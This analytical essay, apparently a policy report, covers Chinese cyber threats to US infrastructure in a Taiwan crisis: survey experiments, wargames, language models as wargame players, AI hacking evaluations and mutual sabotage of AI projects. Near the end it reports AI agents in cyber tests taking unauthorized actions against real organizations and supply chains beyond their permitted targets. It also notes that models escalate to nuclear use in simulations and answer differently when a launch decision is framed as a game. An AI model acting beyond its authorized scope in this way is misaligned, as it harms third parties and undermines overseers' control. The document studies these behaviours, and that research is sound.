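Even that survey begins after the attack, but holding infrastructure at risk is supposed to work beforehand, while Americans still have electricity to lose. To test the threat itself, researchers could tell one group that China can black out American cities if the United States defends Taiwan, tell a second group that China has already done so, and tell a third nothing about blackouts. If support for defending Taiwan fell in the first group and rose in the second, the threat would be useful to Beijing only until Beijing carried it out. That result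 would fit Schelling's theory and count against any Chinese plan to break American morale during a war.

### From a questionnaire to a president

None of the experiments exposes respondents to real hardship, such as three days without heating. Someone imagining a blackout may underestimate how much the hardship could push them to concede, or how angry they would be. Most Ukrainians who had experienced Russian strikes on their cities wanted to keep fighting in 2022, but they were defending their own country. Several of the American surveys also predate the Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the 2026 attacks on water utilities, which may have changed how easily people imagine harm from hackers.

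Leaders also have some freedom to ignore or redirect public anger. Shandler (2026), in *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs*, asked respondents to judge a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. Even a minor cyberattack with little practical effect convinced them that the president had been forceful enough. A president could therefore answer an attack with a harmless operation against a Chinese network instead of a bombing campaign. This supports the Lonergans' argument that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. Satisfying the public this way would be much harder if thousands of Americans had died.

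Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, reported the view that public opinion might press leaders to keep a cyber conflict under control. Fischerkeller thinks academic research gives no basis for such confidence in a crisis, especially one between two nuclear powers. The surveys support the view Marks reported for small attacks when it is unclear who carried them out. They support it much less for a deadly attack by a known rival, and a president might care more about the fleet, allies or China's nuclear weapons than about public opinion. Wargames give some evidence on how people with military and political experience weigh these concerns.

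The surveys also included no one in China, where public anger over an American attack on a power station could make it harder for Xi Jinping to back down. Chinese censors could hide a brief cyberattack from most of the country, which would give Xi more room to ignore it, but they could not hide a blackout in Shanghai from its residents.

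## Wargames and simulated crises

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis and decide what to do as it develops. Unlike most survey respondents, they argue with colleagues, sometimes for hours, before they decide. A game can show which options experienced people consider, what information they ask for and which decisions they struggle to make, though it cannot predict a war.

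### One game or many

Suppose ten former officials play the American cabinet after a blackout and vote for airstrikes. They may have been responding to the blackout, another detail of the scenario, or one persuasive player. To tell which, researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature, as in a survey experiment. If 25 of 50 teams order airstrikes when the blackout kills people, and only 10 of 50 do when it kills nobody, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 time in 100.

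The number of teams matters more than the number of players, because people who talk to one another do not decide independently. A hundred players in ten teams supply ten independent decisions. A game that dozens of teams can play has to be short and simple. Policy exercises usually give one group a detailed scenario instead, which makes them better for exposing problems than for measuring how often people would take a given action.

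### Companies under attack

*Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017) describes a two-day game that the US Naval War College held in July 2017 with about 125 people from companies, local government and federal agencies. The designers prepared 33 cyberattacks for each day, spread across 14 sectors. Some attacks only affected data, while others caused physical damage, deaths or a nuclear accident. The designers randomized the order so that the players' responses would not escalate simply because the attacks became steadily more damaging.

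Two thirds of the actions by companies and by state and local governments were internal measures or public relations. Another 16 percent were requests for help with emergency management, and only 1 percent were requests for retaliation. After major attacks on the electric and nuclear sectors, the players made almost 50 requests for government aid, and three of them sought retaliation, according to War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*.

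These figures are weak evidence of how a president would respond, because power companies are not responsible for retaliating. The players in federal roles were much more eager to retaliate. Those representing the Pentagon and Cyber Command proposed both cyber and conventional options, often unprompted. The designers did not set out to study federal decisions, so they did not measure how far those players would have gone.

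In discussion, the game's players agreed that any cyberattack that killed someone was a national security incident. But Schneider and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the actions players took after deadly attacks and after attacks that killed nobody. Only a nuclear accident made a significant difference, and that result is fragile because so few actions followed one. No player could say how much money an attack would have to cost to count as a national security incident, even after attacks had closed the banks and the stock market.

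The attacker was a state on the first day and an extremist group on the second, but the comparison is weak because other conditions changed too. By the second day the players had practice, and the organizers had taken away their gaming software to simulate degraded networks. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the days.

### Answering in kind

The college's next game to focus on a government's response took place in July 2019. The U.S. Naval War College's *Defend Forward* (2019) describes a contest between Blue State, loosely modeled on the United States, and a rival of similar strength called Red State. Over 100 people took part, about half of them senior figures from finance and energy companies. When the game began, Red was already inside Blue's banks and power companies, mostly to spy but also to gain access it could use in a later conflict.

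Blue's government responded with cyberattacks on Red's finance and energy systems. It stepped up its offensive operations before an election in an allied country that both sides wanted to influence, then reduced them afterwards. A participant's account in ACC Docket's *How Cyber Wargames Help Businesses and the US Government Protect National Security*, apparently of the same game, describes much more aggressive opening moves by Red, with attacks on virtually every major bank and electric utility. Companies could not always tell Red's attacks from the background criminal hacking the designers had added, so the same events may have looked different to different players.

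Red held back from further attacks on Blue's infrastructure for a while. Blue's counterattack may have deterred it, but Red was also concentrating on the election, and it later made some limited attacks anyway. Hostility between the two states rose outside cyberspace.

The business players disliked Blue's strategy. They supported operations to disable Red's hackers, but feared that attacking Red's banks and power companies would provoke an escalation that hurt them more than the original intrusions. Their concern is a useful warning about Washington's policy of defending forward, which can cover both kinds of operation. The college turned to undersea cables in its Digital Straits games of 2026.

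### A way into nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest experiment on cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbor has taken over a border region. In a second, worse crisis, the neighbor invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

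The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a secret way to cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether it learned that the neighbor could do the same to it. If fear of losing control of its nuclear weapons leads a team to use them early, the teams that were vulnerable but lacked the capability themselves should have been the most likely to do so.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first crisis | Nuclear use in the second crisis |
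|---|---|---|
| Access to the enemy's nuclear command, own command secure | 41% | 21% |
| Access, but own command vulnerable too | 38% | 11% |
| Own command vulnerable, no access | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only teams with a way into the enemy's command system used nuclear weapons. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them. The chance that all nine would have had access, if access made no difference, is about 1 in 500. The gap between the two groups with access, 21 versus 11 percent, is only about three teams, so it could easily be luck.

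Players said that access made it look possible to disarm the neighbor. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans to attack the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included the cyberattack. More than 30 percent of the teams without access included the cyberattack in their plans anyway. Vulnerable teams were generally more cautious, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work.

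This counts against the simplest version of the fear that an attack on nuclear command would cause a panicked launch. But some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, or planned to let machines retaliate automatically, which could cause a war later. One team ordered its commanders to answer a successful cyberattack on nuclear command with nuclear weapons. If China cut power to an American base and accidentally disabled its links to nuclear commanders, an order like that would lead to nuclear war.

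The designers deliberately described a cyber weapon that is probably far more powerful than any state has. Each team wrote one plan for each crisis, with no live opponent to respond, so the game measured first responses and not how two governments might provoke each other.

In the first crisis, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves, but 30 percent included cyberattacks on civilian targets. None used nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, 85 percent ordered air attacks, though only 37 percent invaded the neighbor in return.

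### Watching a threat work

Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, found a way to observe successful deterrence, which normally leaves no trace. In their game Tantalus, a successor to their game Signal, a player chooses an action, hears the other players' threats, and may then change the action before it takes effect. A player who drops a planned attack after a relevant threat has visibly been deterred.

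Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats deterred planned cyberattacks about as well as they did conventional ones. Yet players made far fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack, as if they thought such attacks were inevitable. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats.

The first result is the best experimental support so far for the view that Washington could deter attacks on its infrastructure by threatening to punish them. It also fits Rudd's distinction between a catastrophic attack and ordinary intrusion, since the players were forgoing an attack, not giving up access they already had. The last result is less encouraging for Beijing. If a cyber threat is weaker than a nuclear one even when it clearly reaches the right person in a game, a threat that the Chinese government publicly denies should be weaker still.

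Booth and Reddie report the direction of these effects but not their size, so a reader cannot tell whether threats stopped most planned attacks or only a few. Players also have less to lose by standing down than Xi Jinping would, because abandoning an attack on an invented country only loses them a turn, while he might lose Taiwan.

### Three deadly attacks

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding 2025) describes three CSIS exercises meant to create a pressure missing from the experiments above, that of having to explain to freezing or poisoned Americans what the government was doing. Experts from government, industry and universities played members of the US cabinet in groups of nine to eleven. At the end, the organizers asked the players whether the country was at war.

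| Attacker | Attack | Deaths | Confidence about the culprit | At war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Blackouts for several days in February | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 yes, 4 no |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 yes, 2 no |
| Iran | A flood released from the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | All but one yes |

In the Iran game the players moved at once to military strikes. They discussed sinking the Iranian navy, attacking nuclear sites and infrastructure, and overthrowing the government. They worried little about retaliation because they were sure the United States would win.

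The Russia game went very differently. Private security firms disagreed about the culprit, and the players could not agree on how long to wait for better evidence. They considered sending troops to Poland or attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, but one player objected that even moving forces could start a war by miscalculation. The experts in the room said cyber retaliation would take weeks to prepare, and others doubted that Russians, who are used to unreliable services, would mind it much.

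The China game comes closest to the crisis over Taiwan. In its scenario, China had blockaded the island and disrupted roughly half of the American military's communications in the Pacific. Chinese hackers then raised the level of lye in Chicago's water to distract Washington. Several players wanted to respond in kind. One proposed to hit China hard "in the cyber world, and nothing more", while another asked whether the group was really talking about attacking infrastructure on Chinese soil. Some thought China had already done the same to the United States. Others objected to harming Chinese civilians or feared that Beijing would respond with direct military conflict.

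If the poisoning was meant to keep the United States out of a war by holding its attention at home, it failed. The word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11 times. The players wanted domestic agencies to handle Chicago while they got forces moving. They did not think the blockade, the loss of communications or the poisoning amounted to war by itself, but the three together convinced most of them that the United States was already at war.

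All three groups struggled to decide what response would be proportional. The player acting as energy secretary promised to do something proportional "once we're able to identify what the proportional response is". The groups seemed to give less weight to deaths caused indirectly by a failed system than they would have given to deaths from a bomb. Harding assumes that a bomb killing a dozen people in Chicago would have settled the question of war immediately.

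Most of the players said that the attacker's intentions did not matter, and they judged the attack by its damage. This should worry an attacker who expects credit for having meant to cause only a short outage. In her testimony to Congress, *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding proposes making this view official. Washington would announce that it assumes any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to destroy. It would also say that its response would probably be economic or military, since it refuses to target civilian infrastructure. The announcement would spare a future cabinet some of the confusion and might deter a deliberate attack, but it would also make it harder to treat a blackout as an accident if it spread further than the attacker intended.

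### An AI agent plays Beijing

On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. The scenario was a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan in the summer of 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten targets. Five were physical, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved information and AI, such as stolen passwords and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side.

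The American team spread its tokens widely in the first move. The agent, Red Kraken, concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept operating. In the second move, the team protected the main transport hubs, and Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and services that connect shippers to terminals. In the third move, Red Kraken corrupted the data in undefended AI logistics tools so that the Americans would make bad decisions about where to send cargo.

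Much of this pattern follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 30 tokens. If the American side puts three on each of the ten targets, the Chinese side can win any five by putting six on each. An attacker who can concentrate will nearly always find a weak spot against a defender who has to cover everything. This is also true of real networks, but it was built into the game's rules, so the result is not evidence for it. The exercise also set the length of the port closure, without testing whether real hackers could keep the cranes stopped while dockworkers tried to restart them.

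CSIS concludes from the exercise that a trained agent can mimic Beijing well. The agent behaved like Volt Typhoon, but that is to be expected because its designers had trained it on past Chinese operations. Nobody can compare its choices with those Chinese leaders would make in a war, because they have never ordered such a campaign.

DiMolfetta reported that the lawmakers also had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse. The published accounts describe how they defended infrastructure and mention no retaliation. This is poor evidence that they would have held back, because reporters were out of the room and the lawmakers had tokens to spend on defense. Representative Michael McCaul concluded from the exercise that Taiwan is badly prepared for both a military and a cyber fight, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland,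 China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The Taiwan exercise that DiMolfetta covered in October also dealt with pressure on Taipei.

### Restraint, reply in kind or force

The games that let players respond to an attack on the homeland give a fairly consistent answer, though they are few.

| Game | Main response | Use of force |
|---|---|---|
| Naval War College, 2017 | Companies repaired their own systems | Federal players offered options |
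| Naval War College, 2019 | Cyberattacks on the same sectors in the rival state | None reported, but tensions rose |
| CSIS, Russia | Delay and argument over the culprit | Small or indirect options only |
| CSIS, China | Support for a limited cyber reply | Forces already moving because of Taiwan |
| CSIS, Iran | Military strikes and cyberattacks together | Immediate |
| CSIS, Red Kraken | Defense of transport networks | None reported |

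Players used force as their first response only against Iran. That game combined the most deaths, the most certain attribution and the weakest opponent, so its result cannot show which of these mattered most. Harding would like to run 30 to 40 more games that vary the death toll, the opponent's strength, the certainty of attribution and the presence of cyber experts. If each of these four factors had just two versions, there would be 16 combinations, so even 32 games would test each combination only twice.

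A reply in kind was the most popular way to respond to a nuclear-armed rival without starting a larger war. This somewhat supports the Lonergans' argument that cyber operations can relieve pressure on leaders. But players who favored a cyber reply in the China game also expected it to kill people, and the business players in 2019 thought attacks on each other's infrastructure would escalate.

The China game also suggests that whether the United States would use force may be the wrong question about Taiwan, because American forces were already preparing to fight at sea by the time Chicago's water was poisoned. An attack on the homeland could still change where they would fight, and in particular whether the president would allow strikes on mainland China, but none of these games isolated that decision.

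### Language models as leaders

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun using language models as players. Two 2024 studies started much of this work. Rivera and colleagues ran games among invented nations and found that most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and behaved differently after small changes to the scenario.

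In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they would do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a side's action could differ from its announcement.

Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. After a nuclear threat or strike by one side, the other backed off only a quarter of the time. No model picked any of the eight available concessions in about 650 choices. All-out nuclear war happened three times, two of them because of random accidents that Payne had built into the game to make some moves more violent than the player had ordered.

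The figures for the models and for the human teams in the experiment on nuclear command are compatible with similar behavior, though they do not prove it. Only 9 percent of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, a far lower rate than the models', but each team made one decision about that crisis, while a game between models lasted about 16 turns. Someone with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each of 16 independent decisions would do so at least once in 78 percent of games (1 − 0.91<sup>16</sup>).

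A test of single decisions produced much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with different countries in the leading role. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8 to 23 percent of the time, and most of these choices were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers.

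Deadline pressure may explain part of the difference. When Payne's scenarios had no time limit, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game. When it knew the game would end on a certain turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may account for some of the change. A commander who expects an invasion fleet to land in six hours might also take risks that he would refuse if he had a month to decide, but the games do not show this.

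Models are also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the answer options in random order, and models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's choices in a game are therefore a doubtful guide to what it would advise a real official.

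The closest comparison between models and people making the same choices is only partly reassuring. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that American graduate students had used in four simulations, one of them about tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices about 17 to 33 percent of the time.

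Models can therefore resemble people at the start of a crisis but not later, when escalation matters. Even if they matched American students perfectly, we would learn little about how the Politburo would act. The low consistency that Jensen and colleagues found is also relevant to Red Kraken, which Benjamin Jensen helped to present. An agent that attacked the ports in one run might have attacked the railways in the next, and we cannot tell from a single exercise how often it would do either.

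### Playing the enemy

American experts who play Beijing in a wargame know Chinese doctrine, but they may not know how Xi Jinping would weigh the loss of a power station against the loss of Taiwan. In CSIS's three earlier games, nobody played the attacker because the designers had scripted its moves. Those games could therefore show how Americans might misread Beijing, but not the reverse.

Designers also decide what the enemy wants. In the CSIS scenario, Chinese leaders poisoned a large city to distract Washington, and the players found that this made Americans more willing to fight. Real Chinese planners might have foreseen this reaction. A scenario about coercion would be better based on the National Defense University's textbook, which tells officers to leave room for adjustment and explain what they will offer.

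Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021) lists ten parts of a wargame, including the scenario, rules, participants and audience, and warns that a weakness in any one can ruin the result. Participants are a common weakness in games about infrastructure. In Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality* (2019), a player wanted the Naval War College to include engineers and operators as well as executives. Without them, the players may not know whether a utility could restore power manually before political leaders decide how to respond.

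The lack of real danger may make players bolder, since their mistakes have no real consequences, or calmer than people whose own families have lost heat and water. Schneider and colleagues point out that players can become absorbed enough to treat a game as real, and cite Schelling, who saw this happen. But a three-hour game cannot reproduce the exhaustion of a week without sleep.

CSIS's three cabinet games, like most of the surveys, started from an attack that had already happened. In the games, Beijing never offered to spare anything in return for American restraint. Tantalus tested threats made before an attack, but its countries were invented. A game about Taiwan could have Beijing issue its warning before attacking and give the players a believable way to prevent the threatened blackout.

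## AI as a means of attack and data centers as targets

Most of the wargames fixed in advance how much damage hackers could do. That amount is changing because the best AI models can now break into some computer networks without human help. AI projects are also a new kind of target, since the United States and China may each want to sabotage the other's most advanced ones.

### Breaking in without a human operator

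The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose designers planned for attackers and left no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five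 hours* (2026).

A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 1 time in 20, so luck explains little of the result. The test conditions may explain more, because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. A government that trains its own models can leave out such safeguards, but it would still have to get past alarms and security staff.

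Real products are harder to break into, but models are improving there too. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device, but solved none of the challenges in the hardest group.

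*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of OpenAI's safety framework, which means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two may disagree mainly about what counts as hardened, since OpenAI's specialists saw Astra break out of a protected browser and take full control of a protected operating system.

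Earlier in the year, skeptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating what its Claude Mythos Preview model could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. That casts doubt on whether Mythos was unique, but not on whether models had become much better at hacking.

Models have improved least at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52 percent of Irregular's evasion tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51 percent. Volt Typhoon's most unusual achievement was staying undetected in some networks for at least five years, and none of these tests shows that a model could do the same.

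### Models and industrial equipment

Zero Energy contains an office network, not a power station. AISI tests attacks on operational technology with a range called Cooling Tower, which requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The models got steadily further as AISI gave them more computing, with no sign of leveling off, so a state willing to spend more could expect better results.

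AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that no model completed the Cooling Tower test until May 2026, when a new version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI gave the model its initial access to the network. The test shows that a model can sometimes reach and manipulate the controls, but not how long the water would stay off at a real plant, where staff can close a valve by hand.

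AISI also measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, but the test could no longer measure by how much because they succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks.

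AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. At the February rate of progress, models that far behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leading models can. Anyone can download these two models and run them without a company monitoring their use. In a later British and American test, Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also trailed the leading American models, according to AISI. Neither comparison covers models that the Chinese government may keep secret.

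### Scripts for industrial controllers

In August 2026, hackers were using AI-written scripts to probe Siemens controllers in American factories and utilities, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring tools but could read and change a controller's settings. They exploited known flaws and weak passwords, which took much less skill than Astra showed in finding new flaws.

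The agencies judged that the hackers were probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure later. They reported no outage and named no culprit. Iran was an obvious suspect a month after the attacks on American water utilities, but a Chinese group or a criminal gang could use the same scripts.

The hackers' targets are weak evidence that China was not trying to delay American forces. They concentrated on manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings, and transportation is not on the list. To delay American forces, we would expect China to show more interest in railways and ports, although cutting off electricity could disrupt both. The NSA (2026) especially urged operators of national security systems to protect themselves, which suggests that it was worried about military targets too.

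AI could make such attacks harder to attribute. Investigators often recognize a group by the tools it has built over several years. If many groups ask similar models for similar scripts, investigators will learn less from the code about who is responsible. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, this weaker evidence would make retaliation less likely and could encourage several states to attack. The weaker evidence would matter less in a Taiwan crisis if Beijing had made a demand first.

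### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA has been looking for AI tools on the open market. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the requests offered small budgets and allowed three to six months for delivery, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

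Many of the cyber tools CSET describes are for defense. The PLA wanted software to find hidden back doors, act automatically against newly discovered weaknesses, lure intruders into decoy systems and trace them to their source. It also wanted to test the strength of encryption, including a method that Japan's government used until 2013. This testing could protect Chinese networks or help China read other countries' messages.

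These requests are weak evidence that the PLA plans to attack American infrastructure with AI, because it would probably keep its most sensitive purchases secret. They also predate the models that did well in AISI's tests, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything that worked. But the defensive requests suggest that the PLA expects intruders and wants to remove them faster. The United States might then find it harder to keep its access to Chinese networks, even if the Pentagon gets the AI mapping tools it reportedly wants.

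The PLA also asked for systems that would monitor news and social media worldwide, predict political events and help commanders choose a response. CSET links this interest to the PLA's doubts about its officers' judgment and warns that such systems could complicate signaling in a crisis. For example, a system that draws on public sources would account for an angry presidential post but not a private assurance given in Geneva.

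### Easier to gain and easier to lose

If AI helps attackers break in and helps defenders find them, its effect on the threat depends on which side it helps more. For example, if hackers gain 10 new footholds in American utilities each month and defenders remove 10 percent of all existing footholds each month, the total settles at 100, where gains and losses are both 10 a month. In general, the total settles at the monthly gain divided by the share removed each month.

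| Assumption | New footholds a month | Share lost each month | Footholds held | Average life of a foothold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 months |
| AI helps only attackers | 30 | 10% | 300 | 10 months |
| AI helps both equally | 30 | 30% | 100 | About 3 months |
| AI helps defenders more | 20 | 50% | 40 | 2 months |

When AI helps both sides equally, hackers have as many footholds as before but less time to study each one. Volt Typhoon spent nine months moving through one water utility's network before it came close to the controls. Hackers using AI might learn the same network in days, but each new break-in also gives defenders another chance to notice them.

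A crisis could be slightly safer if hackers can quickly replace access they lose. The temptation to use access before losing it is strongest when the access took years to gain, and much weaker when hackers could break in again within a week. The temptation would return if Beijing expected a nationwide US repair campaign to close many of the hackers' routes at once.

Old and poorly staffed systems favor the attacker. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that infrastructure operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades because they cannot shut the equipment down or because the software maker has gone out of business. Popular web browsers, by contrast, receive frequent updates.

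American AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start. Anthropic offers the cyber abilities of its newest model only to vetted organizations, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI planned to begin with a small group of testers. But if freely available models catch up in four to seven months, a utility that takes five years to repair its equipment gains nothing from the delay. AI therefore probably strengthens threats against small water systems more than those against well-defended military bases.

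AI cannot make Beijing more willing to attack. In the earlier inequality, q depends on both Beijing's ability and willingness to carry out its threat. If AI raised the chance that an attack would work from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that Beijing would order one stayed at 0.4, q would rise from 0.2 to 0.36. The threat in the starting case would still fail, because it requires q above 0.5.

Cheap AI hacking also weakens Neuman and Poznansky's idea that a state can show resolve by giving up a secret software flaw. If a model can find another flaw for the price of a dinner, giving one up would demonstrate skill but require little sacrifice.

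### Letting machines retaliate

A government could use AI to retaliate automatically when it detects an attack. This would make its threat of punishment more believable, because a frightened leader could not call off the retaliation at the last moment. Some teams in the wargame about nuclear command planned something similar.

Automatic retaliation would also turn errors into attacks. Suppose a system examines 100 serious alerts a day during a two-week crisis and attributes one in 1,000 to the wrong country. It would have about a 75 percent chance of striking an innocent country at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>1,400</sup>). Requiring an officer to approve each strike would prevent many of these errors, but only if the officer had time to check the evidence and did not simply trust the system.

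An AI agent may also attack a target nobody told it to attack. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a British cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a software supply chain without permission. OpenAI reports that agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

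The evidence on newer models is mixed. In OpenAI's simulation of the conditions behind that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that stays within limits in one setting may therefore exceed them in another.

An AI agent that spreads beyond its target would be a new cause of accidental escalation. If an American agent sent to disable a Chinese port spread by itself into a network used by nuclear forces, Beijing would have no reason to believe it was an accident. Washington might not understand what had happened until it read the agent's records.

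### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments might also threaten AI projects themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

One deterrence argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If the United States were about to build it, China would have reason to stop the project whether or not American developers could control the system. An uncontrolled system could endanger China along with everyone else, and Washington could use a controlled one to overpower China. The United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither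 should try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They also set out a ladder of possible attacks, and the table lists each attack alongside what the victim would probably notice.

| Step | Example | What the victim would probably notice |
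|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Nothing, or a routine intrusion |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting data so that a model learns badly | Disappointing results |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data center's cooling or its power plant | An outage, possibly in nearby towns too |
| Physical attack | Hitting a data center with missiles | An attack on its homeland |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | The approach of a general war |

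The upper steps are close to the threats against infrastructure that China and the United States already prepare, but here the attacker wants to stop the project whether or not its rival gives in. In Schelling's terms, sabotage is nearer to brute force than to coercion. The threat is therefore more credible than a threat to black out a city after the fleet has sailed, because the attack would still be useful if deterrence had failed.

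MAIM depends on each side being able to see the other's progress, reach its data centers and know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. They also want both sides to agree not to fortify their projects. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could attack it during construction.

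### Where is the red line?

Nobody has agreed on how much AI progress would justify an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm from American dominance at 1,000 and the expected harm from attacking at 50, mostly because of the risk of war. If an attack would certainly stop an American AI project, they would gain by attacking once they saw more than a 5 percent chance that the project would bring dominance. If they put that chance at 10 percent, they would have reason to attack, and American leaders who put it at 2 percent would not expect it.

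Inspections could narrow this disagreement, but progress in AI is hard to see from outside. Satellite images can show the number of buildings and cooling towers, but they could not have shown that a newer version of Mythos Preview would solve an industrial range that no earlier model had solved. AISI noted that large improvements do not always come with the release of a new model.

Quieter kinds of sabotage, like a secret doomsday machine, also can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about them. Training often fails for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for a saboteur. But developers who blame a software bug will fix it and try again, unaware that anyone has threatened them, so the sabotage can delay their project without deterring the next one.

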